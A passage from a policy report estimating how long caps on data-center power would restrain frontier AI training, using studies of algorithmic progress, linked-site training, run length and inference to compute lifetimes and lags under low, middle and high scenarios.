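The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a developer who had stayed at 10^16 FLOP, all the methods together might have reduced the compute needed by only a factor of 20, or roughly 1.3-fold a year.

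These factors are very uncertain. If the difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the total could range from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at 10^16 FLOP. The scale-dependent changes still make up most of the gain across that range. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

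*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organization Forethought, uses an earlier version of these results to estimate efficiency gains at a fixed amount of compute. It estimates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months (3.3-fold a year) from 2017 to 2025 if compute grew as it did historically, but only about every 13 months (1.9-fold a year) for a developer who stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Nearly all of the slower gain comes from one change, the switch to Transformers.

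Scale may matter even more than this. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each word, as a constant twofold saving. Forethought cites two studies in which the saving grows with compute, reaching 7-fold at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20-fold at 10^20 FLOP in the other. Forethought also thinks the gains from reinforcement learning for reasoning are likely to depend on scale, because a model that almost never solves a task has few successes to learn from. Nobody has measured this cleanly. Forethought concludes that a hard limit on the size of training runs would work better than earlier estimates suggested.

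A site under a gigawatt cap can supply roughly seven times the compute of Grok 4, a scale developers have not yet explored thoroughly. Methods that help only at that scale may still be undiscovered, so algorithmic gains could stay fast for a few years and then fade. A 20 MW cap, by contrast, would limit developers to a scale at which many have already worked.

### Progress with compute held constant

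The most direct evidence on algorithmic gains at a fixed compute budget comes from Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They took one published training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of them, and compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest text cut the compute needed by a factor of 12 compared with the oldest, and the newest recipe cut it by a factor of 3.7. Using both cut it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year.

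A frontier developer's rate is probably higher than this. The experiment used tiny models and left out reinforcement learning, expert-written text and text generated by other models. But most of the gain came from filtering the same web pages better, which can't continue forever. Patel and Han also suspect that careful filtering helps large models less, because those models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text without much harm.

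Recent frontier models suggest that fast progress doesn't always need more compute. In his review for Epoch AI, Ho observes that capabilities improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He again credits this more to better data than to scale-dependent methods. He also warns against relying too heavily on Gundlach's results, which extrapolate from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude.

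### The need for large experiments

Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has reported that ideas that help a small model often fail in a large one. Researchers therefore need to test some ideas at close to the scale of the final training run, and a shortage of compute for these tests could hold up progress no matter how many researchers a company has.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well research labor can replace compute. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two, based on how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute got cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity above 1 means that labor can largely make up for scarce compute, and an elasticity of 0 means that extra labor achieves nothing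 without extra compute.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labor at 2.58 when they counted all research compute alike. When they instead counted the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The same data therefore imply either that labor replaces compute easily or that it can't replace compute at all, depending on how compute is measured. The data are also weak, because Whitfill and Wu had to assume that research compute was always a third of training compute.

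Even if near-frontier experiments are the bottleneck for algorithmic progress, a cap on single sites could loosen it. The number of such experiments a company can run is its research compute divided by the compute of a frontier run. Under the cap, the compute of a frontier run on one site grows 1.34-fold a year. If the company keeps adding permitted sites and its research compute grows 3.3-fold a year, the number of full-size experiments it can run grows about 2.5-fold a year. Without a cap, frontier runs grow faster, which offsets much or all of the growth in research compute. The bottleneck would tighten if electricity, money or the law also limited the total number of sites.

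### Barnett's catalog of innovations

Researchers found many important methods with very little compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cataloged 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, he added up the compute used to train every model for the paper that introduced it and, where possible, recorded the combined speed of the chips used.

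The original Transformer paper, for example, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no compute, because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently and researchers could check them without training a whole model. Some of these, such as techniques for dividing a model across a large cluster, did need many chips at once.

From Barnett's list one can count how many of the innovations would have fit under a limit on the compute spent on each.

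| Limit on compute per innovation (FLOP) | Innovations within the limit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 18 of 36 | 50% |
| 10^22 | 24 of 36 | 67% |
| 10^23 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| 10^24 | 36 of 36 | 100% |

Barnett reports that limiting compute to either the amount used to train GPT-2 or eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of the algorithmic innovations he studied. He concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

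Facility caps are far looser than the limits he considered. At the useful speed in the earlier worked case, a 20 MW site could run the catalog's most compute-intensive set of experiments (3.85 × 10^23 FLOP) in about 13 hours, and repeat the reported experiments for all 36 innovations in about two days. The largest cluster in the catalog was about as fast as 480 H100s, while a 20 MW site holds the equivalent of about 23,200.

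The catalog understates how much compute research takes. It includes only published experiments, which leaves out failed ideas and much of the later work of checking that a method still helps at scale. It also omits methods that companies keep secret and everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning for reasoning. Among innovations that needed significant compute, the amount needed has risen about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median will reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which Barnett thinks is high enough for strict limits to have some effect. A 20 MW site could still supply that much compute in less than a day and a half.

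Barnett also counts every innovation equally, whereas Gundlach and colleagues find that a few account for most of the gain. The two results are compatible, because finding a method takes much less compute than getting its full benefit. A facility cap would barely have delayed the invention of the Transformer, but a developer limited to small training runs would have gained far less from it.

### Research aimed at efficiency

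Developers who can't build larger sites have more reason to look for ways to use less compute. Barnett expects researchers short of compute to run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and favor methods suited to smaller systems. Past rates of algorithmic progress come from a period when the leading developers could usually buy more chips, so they may understate what researchers can achieve with limited compute.

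Developers could save a lot of training compute without any new invention by cutting back on the extra-long training that makes small models cheap to run. Patel and Han say that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained in this sense. If that means 100 times the compute-optimal amount of text per parameter, the standard scaling law implies that a developer could reach the same loss with about a fifth of the training compute by training a model with about five times as many parameters on less text. The larger model would cost roughly five times as much to run.

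Under a cap that limits training but leaves plenty of sites for serving users, some developers would accept the higher cost of serving a larger model to save training compute. They could make this saving only once, and a developer who relies heavily on reinforcement learning would lose part of it, because a larger model also needs more compute to generate text during training. But if effective compute at a capped site grows fourfold a year, a full fivefold saving would shorten the time the cap limits frontier AI by about 14 months.

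### AI systems that do the research

AI systems already write code and run experiments for their developers, and a facility cap wouldn't stop a company from using them at its other sites. If these systems make research much faster, algorithmic gains could speed up even though the largest training runs stay the same size.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (September 2026) examines whether this process could sustain its own acceleration, so that progress would keep getting faster without any growth in staff or compute. The paper calculates that each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. A rough estimate based on how much AI speeds up engineers puts the actual effect at about 9% since coding agents appeared. That is too weak, but the effect has been growing, and the paper doesn't rule out that it will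 soon be strong enough.

Even below that threshold, AI assistance speeds up progress, by an amount that depends on which tasks AI systems can take over. They will probably help most where a computer can check the result quickly, for instance in making code run faster on a chip. Such gains can run out: a program that already uses half of a chip's peak speed can become at most twice as fast. Progress would then speed up briefly and slow again, unless AI systems also got better at the harder parts of research.

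AI systems may be well suited to improving data. Patel and Han report researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that many past data improvements are the kind that automated researchers could test by trial and error. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that a shortage of data would slow AI-driven acceleration but not stop it.

Ho expects strong compute bottlenecks, but gives roughly a 15% chance that, once AI research is automated, software efficiency will improve 100,000-fold in one year. At that pace, a capped site would make up for a 100-fold compute gap in about five months.

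### Forecasts under slower compute growth

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) forecast AI progress from growth in compute. They use METR's time horizon, the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments. Because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they infer that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute's growth rate on a logarithmic scale would also halve the horizon's.

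Whitfill and colleagues' main scenario uses OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, which slows after about 2028. In that scenario, AI agents reach a one-month horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, they reach it seven years later than under the old trend. The delays are more informative than the dates, which rest on data that end in 2025. When Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth slows the horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%.

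The model can also estimate how fast algorithms improve under a facility cap. If experiment compute grows by a factor of x each year, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows by a factor of x^0.95 each year. The exponent is an estimate for OpenAI. In the version with human researchers, staff growth of 1.6-fold a year provides about two thirds of the research input, and compute provides the rest.

| Experiment compute under the cap | Algorithmic gain, compute only | Algorithmic gain, compute and staff |
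|---|---|---|
| Grows 3.3× a year because companies add permitted sites | 3.1× a year | 2.0× a year |
| Grows 1.34× a year because only the chips improve | 1.3× a year | 1.5× a year |

A cap's effect on algorithmic progress therefore depends heavily on whether companies may keep adding sites. But the model assumes that AI systems can't accelerate research by themselves, so it isn't evidence against that possibility. The 0.95 may also be too low. Ho points out that such estimates assume threefold algorithmic progress a year and would be several times higher if the true rate has been about tenfold.

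### Low, middle and high rates

A low rate of 1.5-fold a year is plausible if gains depend strongly on scale and total research compute nearly stops growing. This rate is close to the 1.57-fold that Patel and Han measured at constant compute, and to the model's results when only the chips improve. Progress could be slower still only if reasoning methods and AI-assisted research added almost nothing.

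The middle rate, threefold, is at the lower end of the historical frontier range. The assumptions behind it are that companies keep adding permitted research sites and that the loss of scale-dependent gains roughly cancels the benefits of AI assistance and greater attention to efficiency. It is the most reasonable single choice for a facility cap because such a cap leaves most research possible.

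The high rate is sixfold, which is the pace estimated from combined benchmarks with no slowdown from the cap. Progress could continue at that pace if most of it comes from data and reasoning methods, which may depend less on larger runs, or if AI systems make up for whatever the cap takes away. The rate could also be higher, because Ho's best guess for recent progress is tenfold and automated research could go faster.

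| Scenario | Algorithmic gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year, with 1.34× from hardware | Lifetime with a compute gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5× | 2.0× | 6.6 years |
| Middle | 3× | 4.0× | 3.3 years |
| High | 6× | 8.0× | 2.2 years |

All three are frontier rates. If a larger site that the cap doesn't limit trains such a model first, the catch-up rate of 10- to 16-fold a year applies instead.

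## Several permitted sites, longer training runs and inference

A facility cap doesn't stop a developer from linking several permitted sites or training for longer. Either would provide more than the 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP calculated in the gigawatt example, even without better chips or methods.

### Total capacity under a site cap

In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW of electricity if they all ran at full power. It multiplied the number of chips sold by their rated power, then by 2.5 to get facility power, which includes servers, networking and cooling. The estimate includes chips that buyers hadn't yet installed. Under a 1 GW cap on each site's facility power, about 30 sites could have housed them all.

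The total has grown since. In late November 2026 Epoch AI listed 99 sites with a combined 20.4 GW of facility power. Epoch estimates that these sites hold about 45% of the world's AI capacity, which would put the world total at around 45 GW. Because the coverage estimate is uncertain, the total could be anywhere from 26 to 68 GW, though the low end is unlikely because it is below the 2025 figure.

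Only two of the 99 sites exceed 1 GW of IT power: New Carlisle, at 1,037 MW, and Colossus 2, which Epoch now puts at 1,246 MW. Capping both at 1 GW would remove 283 MW, less than 2% of the IT power Epoch tracks. This calculation doesn't apply to a limit on total power or chips.

Individual developers also use more than a gigawatt in total. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, mostly rented from cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites outside forecasts that OpenAI and Anthropic will each have 5–6 GW by the end of 2026, and an internal OpenAI forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. None of this growth requires a site above 1 GW. How much this growth weakens a cap depends on whether a developer can use several sites for one training run.

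### Epoch's 10 GW training run

In Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla and Anton Troynikov designed a training run that would use 10 GW of facility power across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site is near a gas power plant with roughly 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of dedicated optical fiber would connect the sites in a ring. At 30% utilization, the sites' 3.7 million Blackwell chips would deliver 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the training compute of Grok 4.

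The design uses data parallelism, in which every site has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of text. Before starting the next batch, the sites combine their proposed changes to the parameters so that all copies stay identical. The network has to be fast enough that the chips don't wait long for this exchange.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Model size | 72 trillion parameters |
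| Training text | 2 × 10^15 word fragments |
| Text per batch | 1.1 billion word fragments |
| Number of batches | 1.8 million |
| Computing time per batch | 4.8 seconds |
| Data to exchange per batch, at 16 bits per parameter | 1.15 × 10^15 bits |
| Sending time at 6 × 10^15 bits per second | 0.19 seconds |
| Signal travel time around the ring | 0.02 seconds |

The exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, less than 5% of the computing time, so it would add at most five days to the 100-day run. The delay would probably be shorter, because sites can start exchanging results before they finish a batch.

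Each link would need 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable, but this is affordable for a project this large. Sevilla and Troynikov estimate that the fiber would cost $290 million and the switches $120 million. Together, that $410 million is less than 1% of the $90 billion they estimate for building the data centers, and the racks would cost another $150 billion.

The batch size is probably the weakest assumption, because it is extrapolated from much smaller training runs. DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million word fragments per batch. With batches that small, each would take only 0.27 seconds to compute, and a 0.22-second exchange could make the run almost twice as long. But the design also assumes that the whole run is pretraining, which is the hardest kind of training to divide between sites. Developers would use much of the compute for reinforcement learning and generating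 training data, which are easier to divide.

Sevilla and Troynikov conclude that such a run is feasible but that companies would enlarge single sites first. Long links can fail and complicate the software, and every additional site needs its own permits and workers. A single large site can also run any training method, including future ones that might need more communication than long links can carry.

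### How a cap changes that conclusion

Developers' preference for single sites only matters while they are allowed to enlarge them. Sevilla and Troynikov expect developers to spread training over distant sites when they have no other option, and a binding cap puts them in that position. A developer that wants a 10 GW run under a 1 GW cap can link ten sites or settle for a much smaller run. If Epoch's figures are roughly right, the added network expense and delay are small compared with the benefit of ten times the compute.

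Some developers might link sites even without a cap, because several smaller sites in different regions can be easier to power than one huge one. Epoch reports that grid connection requests above 200 MW take over 55 months to process, and that utilities are often reluctant to sign very large contracts with a single customer.

A 20 MW cap would make linking much harder. Twenty-three such sites would total only 460 MW, and a 10 GW run would need 500. By Epoch's rack figures, a 20 MW site holds about 100 Blackwell racks, whose network ports can carry about 2.9 × 10^15 bits per second, less than half of what one link in the design requires. Developers could still link small sites to train smaller models, or use methods that exchange less data. *The Closing Window* notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on such methods, so this obstacle may not last.

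The law could also count linked sites as a single site, as the moratorium bill may do for sites under common control. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from other companies, so a court would have to decide who controls a rented site.

Satellite images don't show which sites are training the same model, so inspectors would need network records or access to the developer's systems, though a new long-distance fiber route does leave permit records. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue that fears of losing track of the chips are overstated because only around a dozen companies own the data centers that matter. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

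### What companies have linked so far

Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings. Epoch suspects it used two to four, on or near one campus. In May 2025 Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model, using two data centers 1,000 km apart. Microsoft has said it wants a network of large AI data centers in distant regions that can train models together.

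Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that Microsoft, Google and other large companies are already building interconnected gigawatt-scale sites. But in June 2026 Epoch AI wrote that training clusters spanning several campuses were still uncommon, and that developers had demonstrated them only below frontier scale. The first frontier run across distant sites may therefore go less smoothly than the calculation suggests.

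The number of sites a developer could link depends on how much of its computing it can spare for training. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing for research and training. At that split, a developer with 5–6 GW at the end of 2026 would have 2.5–3 GW for training, enough for up to three sites under a 1 GW cap on facility power. If OpenAI reaches 12 GW by the end of 2027, it could link six sites at the same split. Linking ten would use most of its computing and leave much less for its users.

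### Why longer runs help only up to a point

A longer training run uses more compute without needing more power capacity. Epoch AI found that training runs had been getting 26–50% longer each year and that many now exceed 100 days. It expects this growth to slow to 10–20% a year because developers want to use new methods quickly.

Waiting has a benefit too, since a run that starts later can use better chips and methods. Suppose a developer has to finish a model by a set date, T years from now, and can't change the chips or methods once the run has started. If the run lasts d years, it starts at T − d. Its effective compute is then proportional to

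d × g^(T − d)

where g is the yearly growth factor from the lifetime formula. A longer run increases the first factor but reduces the second, because it has to start earlier. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero gives 1 − d × ln(g) = 0, so the best length is

d = 1 / ln(g)

If hardware efficiency grows 1.4-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, g is 4.2 and the best length is 0.70 years, or about eight months.

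| Length of run | Training compute on the same chips, relative to 100 days | Effective compute by the same finish date, relative to 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 days | 0.5× | 0.6× |
| 100 days | 1× | 1× |
| 200 days | 2× | 1.35× |
| 254 days (the best length) | 2.5× | 1.4× |
| 1 year | 3.7× | 1.3× |
| 2 years | 7.3× | 0.6× |

An eight-month training run uses 2.5 times the compute of a 100-day run on the same chips. If both must finish on the same date, the longer run's advantage is only 1.4-fold, because it has to start five months earlier. The 2.5 figure applies if a cap's lifetime ends when a large enough run can start, and the 1.4 figure applies if it ends when the model is finished. With a fixed finish date, a two-year run is no better than a 50-day run.

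A cap that slows algorithmic progress gives developers a reason to train for longer, which offsets a little of the cap's effect. At a g of 2, the low scenario for progress under a cap, the best run length is about 17 months, which uses 5.3 times the compute of a 100-day run. At a g of 8, the best length is under six months.

Developers can improve the data during a run, add newer chips or continue training an older model, and each of these makes long runs somewhat better than the formula implies. Competition makes long runs less attractive, because a company that trains for eight months has nothing new to sell from that run until it ends.

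### Using a trained model

Inference, which means running a trained model to answer questions or carry out tasks, needs much less computing in one place than training does. According to *The Closing Window*, a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Copies of the model can work separately, so a company can spread them over any number of permitted sites without fast links between them.

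If each copy needs one eight-chip Rubin server, which draws about 24 kW, a site with 20 MW of IT power could run about 830 copies and a gigawatt site about 42,000. Each copy can serve many users at once. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses around 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word prompt, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. At that rate, 20 MW is enough for about 33 million replies an hour.

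Power still limits how much work the copies do. A model that reasons ten times as long before each answer can give only about a tenth as many answers from the same power. An agent working through a long task in many steps uses far more energy than a short chat. But chips are improving quickly at this kind of work. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while total 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include newly installed chips, but the gap between them suggests that estimates based on FLOP understate how much more a capped site can do with a trained model each year.

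A facility cap therefore does little to restrain models that already exist, whether developers trained them before the cap or in a country without one. Longer reasoning might also give a permitted model capabilities the cap was meant to prevent, without a larger training run. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* suggests that governments might then have to monitor inference, although reasoning that takes a lot of compute may be possible only in large clusters that inspectors already watch.

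### How much each route adds

Each factor below is relative to a 100-day training run on a single site at the cap, except the inference factor, which is relative to the number of copies one site can run. All the factors assume a 1 GW cap on facility power and a g of 4.2.

| Route | Factor | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Linked sites, end of 2026 | up to 3× training compute | half of a 5–6 GW fleet is available for training |
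| Linked sites, end of 2027 | up to 6× training compute | half of a 12 GW fleet is available for training |
| Ten linked sites | about 10× training compute | the developer gives up most other uses |
| Eight-month run | 2.5× training compute, or 1.4× effective compute by a fixed finish date | chips and methods stay fixed during the run |
| Inference at other sites | 5–6× as many copies, with no increase in training compute | a 5–6 GW fleet runs only inference |

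The gains from linking sites and from training longer multiply. Three linked sites and an eight-month run give 7.5 times the training compute of one site in 100 days, and ten linked sites give 25 times over the same eight months. If training must finish by a fixed date, three sites and the longer run give about 4.2 times the effective compute, as much as a year of progress in chips and algorithms at the assumed rate.

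## Estimating the lifetime of a gigawatt ban

Suppose that at the end of 2026 governments everywhere ban data centers with more than 1 GW of IT power, and every owner complies. Using the earlier figures, the largest permitted site can put about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP into a 100-day training run. If a capability needs R times as much, the ban prevents it for ln(R) / ln(g) years, where g is the yearly growth factor for effective compute at constant power. The lifetimes and delays below are this report's own calculations from these inputs, not published estimates.

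### How long the ban prevents a fixed capability

Better chips contribute a factor of about 1.4 a year to g if owners may install them. Better algorithms and data contribute 1.5, 3 or 6 in the low, middle and high scenarios for progress under a cap. With the middle scenario and a compute gap of 10, the calculation is:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in effective compute | 1.4 × 3 | 4.2 |
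| Logarithm of the growth | ln(4.2) | 1.435 |
| Logarithm of the gap | ln(10) | 2.303 |
| Lifetime | 2.303 / 1.435 | 1.6 years |

The same steps give the other lifetimes, in years:

| Algorithmic gain per year | Gap of 10, refresh allowed | Gap of 100, refresh allowed | Gap of 10, refresh barred | Gap of 100, refresh barred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× (low) | 3.1 | 6.2 | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 3× (middle) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
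| 6× (high) | 1.1 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 60× (extreme catch-up rate) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

In the middle scenario with refresh allowed, a permitted site could start training a model with a gap of 10 in August 2028 and one with a gap of 100 in March 2030. Each model would be finished at least 100 days after its training started.

The hardware gain of 1.4 is at the upper end of the measured range, but a gain of 1.34 would lengthen these lifetimes by less than five months. Chips arrive in generations, but this also makes little difference. An owner might fit a gigawatt site with Rubin hardware in 2027, raising its computing speed about 1.8-fold, and never replace it. In the middle scenario, a gap of 10 would then close at almost the same time as in the table, and a gap of 100 would close about five months later.

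Barring chip refresh helps most when algorithms improve slowly. With a gap of 10, it adds 2.6 years in the low scenario but only about two and a half months in the high one. These columns also assume that no permitted site gets better chips, even if it is built after the ban. If the law froze the chips only in existing buildings, a company could build a new site just below a gigawatt and fill it with the latest hardware.

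The bottom row uses the 60-fold catch-up rate that Scher calculated at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Under a worldwide ban, the stronger model to catch up with could come only from a secret site or several linked sites. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need to restrict some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. That claim fits the bottom row better than the other three.

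### What the gaps correspond to

With the methods of late 2026, a gap of 10 means a training run of 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 70 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and a gap of 100 means about 700 times. Nobody knows which capabilities would appear at those scales, so it may help to compare a permitted site with the larger sites that companies plan or expect to need.

The largest site that Epoch AI lists is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, with a planned 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028. A gigawatt site with the same chips and methods would trail it by a factor of 2.26. At the middle rates, this gap closes in ln(2.26) / ln(4.2) = 0.57 years, or about seven months. So if Fairwater could start a training run in May 2028, a permitted site could start an equally good one that December. The wait is about 13 months in the low scenario and less than five in the high one.

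Ostrovsky writes that training a frontier model could require 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. The gap between a gigawatt site and a 10 GW run on the same chips at the start of 2030 would be larger, at a factor of 10. At the middle rates, the site could match that run about 1.6 years later, in August 2031.

The 10 GW figure falls within a wide range. T&D World's *EPRI, Epoch AI Joint Report Forecasts Surging Power Demand* (August 2025) reported a forecast by Epoch and EPRI, an electric power research institute, of more than 4 GW for a leading training run by 2030. Longterm Wiki, which reproduces Epoch's summary of the study, gives the range as 4 to 16 GW. At the middle rates, a permitted site would need one year to match a 4 GW run and 1.9 years to match a 16 GW run.

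These forecasts probably include power for cooling, which doesn't count toward the ban's limit. If IT equipment uses 7.7 of the 10 GW, the wait falls from 1.6 to 1.4 years.

The comparison also treats the 10 GW as if it were all in one place. Ostrovsky points out that the largest power plant in the United States generates about 7 GW, and expects companies to connect several data centers by fiber instead. A ban on gigawatt sites would then force them to use more, smaller sites for a run they would have divided anyway.

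### The lag behind a world without the ban

The relative test measures how far behind the ban leaves developers, which depends on how fast the largest sites would have grown without it.

According to Epoch AI, the record for IT power at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2^(12/10) = 2.3-fold growth a year. At the middle rates, effective compute at the largest site would therefore grow 4.2 × 2.3 = 9.7-fold a year without the ban and 4.2-fold with it. On a logarithmic scale, the capped developers would advance at ln(4.2) / ln(9.7) = 63% of the uncapped pace. After three years, they would have made 1.9 years of uncapped progress, leaving them 1.1 years behind.

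| Scenario | Yearly growth with the ban | Yearly growth without it | Relative pace | Lag after three years | Delay to a capability with a gap of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.1× | 4.8× | 47% | 1.6 years | 3.3 years |
| Middle | 4.2× | 9.7× | 63% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |
| High | 8.4× | 19× | 72% | 0.8 years | 0.6 years |

In the middle scenario, the ban prevents a capability with a gap of 100 for 3.2 years. Developers would have needed two years to reach it without the ban, so the ban adds only 1.2 years. It adds a longer delay in the low scenario because growth in power accounts for a larger share of progress there.

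These estimates assume that both worlds start with a gigawatt site, that developers use the largest site the same way in both, and that algorithms improve equally fast. Starting from New Carlisle's 1,037 MW would add only about a week to the lag in the middle scenario.

The assumption that record power keeps doubling every ten months is more doubtful. Epoch's table of record holders starts with Google's Papillion site at 237 MW in August 2024 and reaches 1,037 MW at New Carlisle in October 2026, which implies a doubling time of about twelve months. From New Carlisle to Fairwater Wisconsin in May 2028, the planned doubling time is about 17 months. Epoch includes a planned site only once construction has begun, so its table could miss a larger one, but a company that hasn't broken ground yet would struggle to finish such a site by May 2028.

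Chip supply also points to slower growth. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If record power grows 2.3-fold a year and hardware efficiency 1.4-fold, computing speed at the largest site grows 3.2-fold. The largest site would then need an ever larger share of the chips sold, which can't continue indefinitely.

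Epoch AI argues that compute growth may also slow because larger projects take longer to complete. A developer can rent a small number of chips almost immediately, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. A very large data center or power plant takes two to three years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. Epoch's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year between planning a project and using its results. This estimate applies mainly to a company's total compute, and Epoch thinks training runs could keep growing quickly for a year or two by using a larger share of that total.

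At 3.2-fold a year, computing speed at the largest site grows tenfold in about two years. If tenfold growth took three years instead, the lag after three years of the ban would be about eight months at the middle rates. Using the growth rate of the planned sites gives a lag of about nine months. Both estimates are probably more realistic than 1.1 years, because the ten-month doubling already seems to be ending.

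The lag could also be longer. If the ban slowed algorithmic gains from threefold to 1.5-fold a year while an uncapped world kept the higher rate, capped developers would be two years behind after three years, even with the fast ten-month doubling. But if capped developers linked three permitted sites while uncapped developers kept to one, the original lag of 1.1 years would shrink to about 0.6 years.

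### A 240 MW cap in 2024

History offers a partial test of the method. Suppose governments had capped IT power at 240 MW in August 2024, just above the record at the time. At the 720 H100-equivalents per megawatt of the original Colossus 1, a permitted site would have held about 173,000. With 35% utilization, as in the gigawatt case, it could have supplied

173,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 5 × 10^26 FLOP

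in 100 days. That is about the size of Grok 4, which Epoch AI still lists as the largest known training run. The cap would therefore have done nothing to prevent a model like Grok 4, even though it would have frozen site power at the 2024 record. xAI actually trained the model at Colossus 1, which had 278 MW in February 2025, only 16% more than this cap.

A separate estimate from Epoch AI suggests that a capped site could have trained Grok 4 even faster. Epoch estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, so 173,000 H100s could finish it in 59 days. But performing the estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP in that many H100-hours would require each chip to average about 56% of 10^15 FLOP per second, well above the assumed 35%. Epoch warns that its estimates of both the compute and the hours rest largely on vague public statements by xAI. If the higher speed is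 right and also holds for a gigawatt site, that site would supply 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, and the ban would fail about four months earlier at the middle rates.

The choice of chips would have mattered too. Google's Papillion site had more power than any other site but only about 80,000 H100-equivalents, so it would have needed about seven months for the same run.

Other leading models of 2025 would have fitted easily under the cap. Epoch AI speculatively puts Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which the capped site could have supplied in a month. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* attributes GPT-5's smaller run to improvements in training after pretraining. Applying them to a larger run would have taken more time, and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. OpenAI's spending on research compute grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion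 in 2025. A site cap would hardly have affected that spending, since experiments can run at many sites.

The cap would probably have started to bind soon after Grok 4. The earlier extrapolation from Grok 4 puts the largest run at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in November 2026. A 240 MW site with the hardware of Colossus 2 could supply about 8 × 10^26 FLOP. Closing this gap, a factor of roughly 5, would take about a year at the middle rates.

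The test supports the conversion from megawatts to FLOP, but it isn't independent evidence, because Grok 4 was also used to check the assumptions behind the conversion. It doesn't test the algorithmic gain. Testing that would require knowing what the best developers could have achieved with constant compute since 2024.

### CNAS's estimate for restricted developers

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a related calculation in *Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), which examined how far U.S. export controls on advanced chips would set back developers in China. It concluded that these developers could match frontier models with a delay of two to three years.

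CNAS assumed that algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year, doubling every 8.4 months, and that chip performance per dollar doubles every 2.1 years. In its scenario, restricted developers get no chips better than those of 2020 but can buy as many old ones as they can afford. Their costs are nearly four times everyone else's in 2024 and about ten times by 2027.

A tenfold cost disadvantage works like a compute gap of 10. If algorithms improve 2.7-fold a year, they alone close that gap in ln(10) / ln(2.7) = 2.3 years, which is within CNAS's range. The closest figure for the gigawatt ban is 2.1 years, which assumes a gap of 10, the middle rate of algorithmic progress, and no chip refresh. The two figures are close because they use almost the same algorithmic rate, so CNAS's estimate isn't independent evidence for the table. If owners may refresh their chips, the ban's figure falls to 1.6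 years, below CNAS's two to three, because better chips help close the gap.

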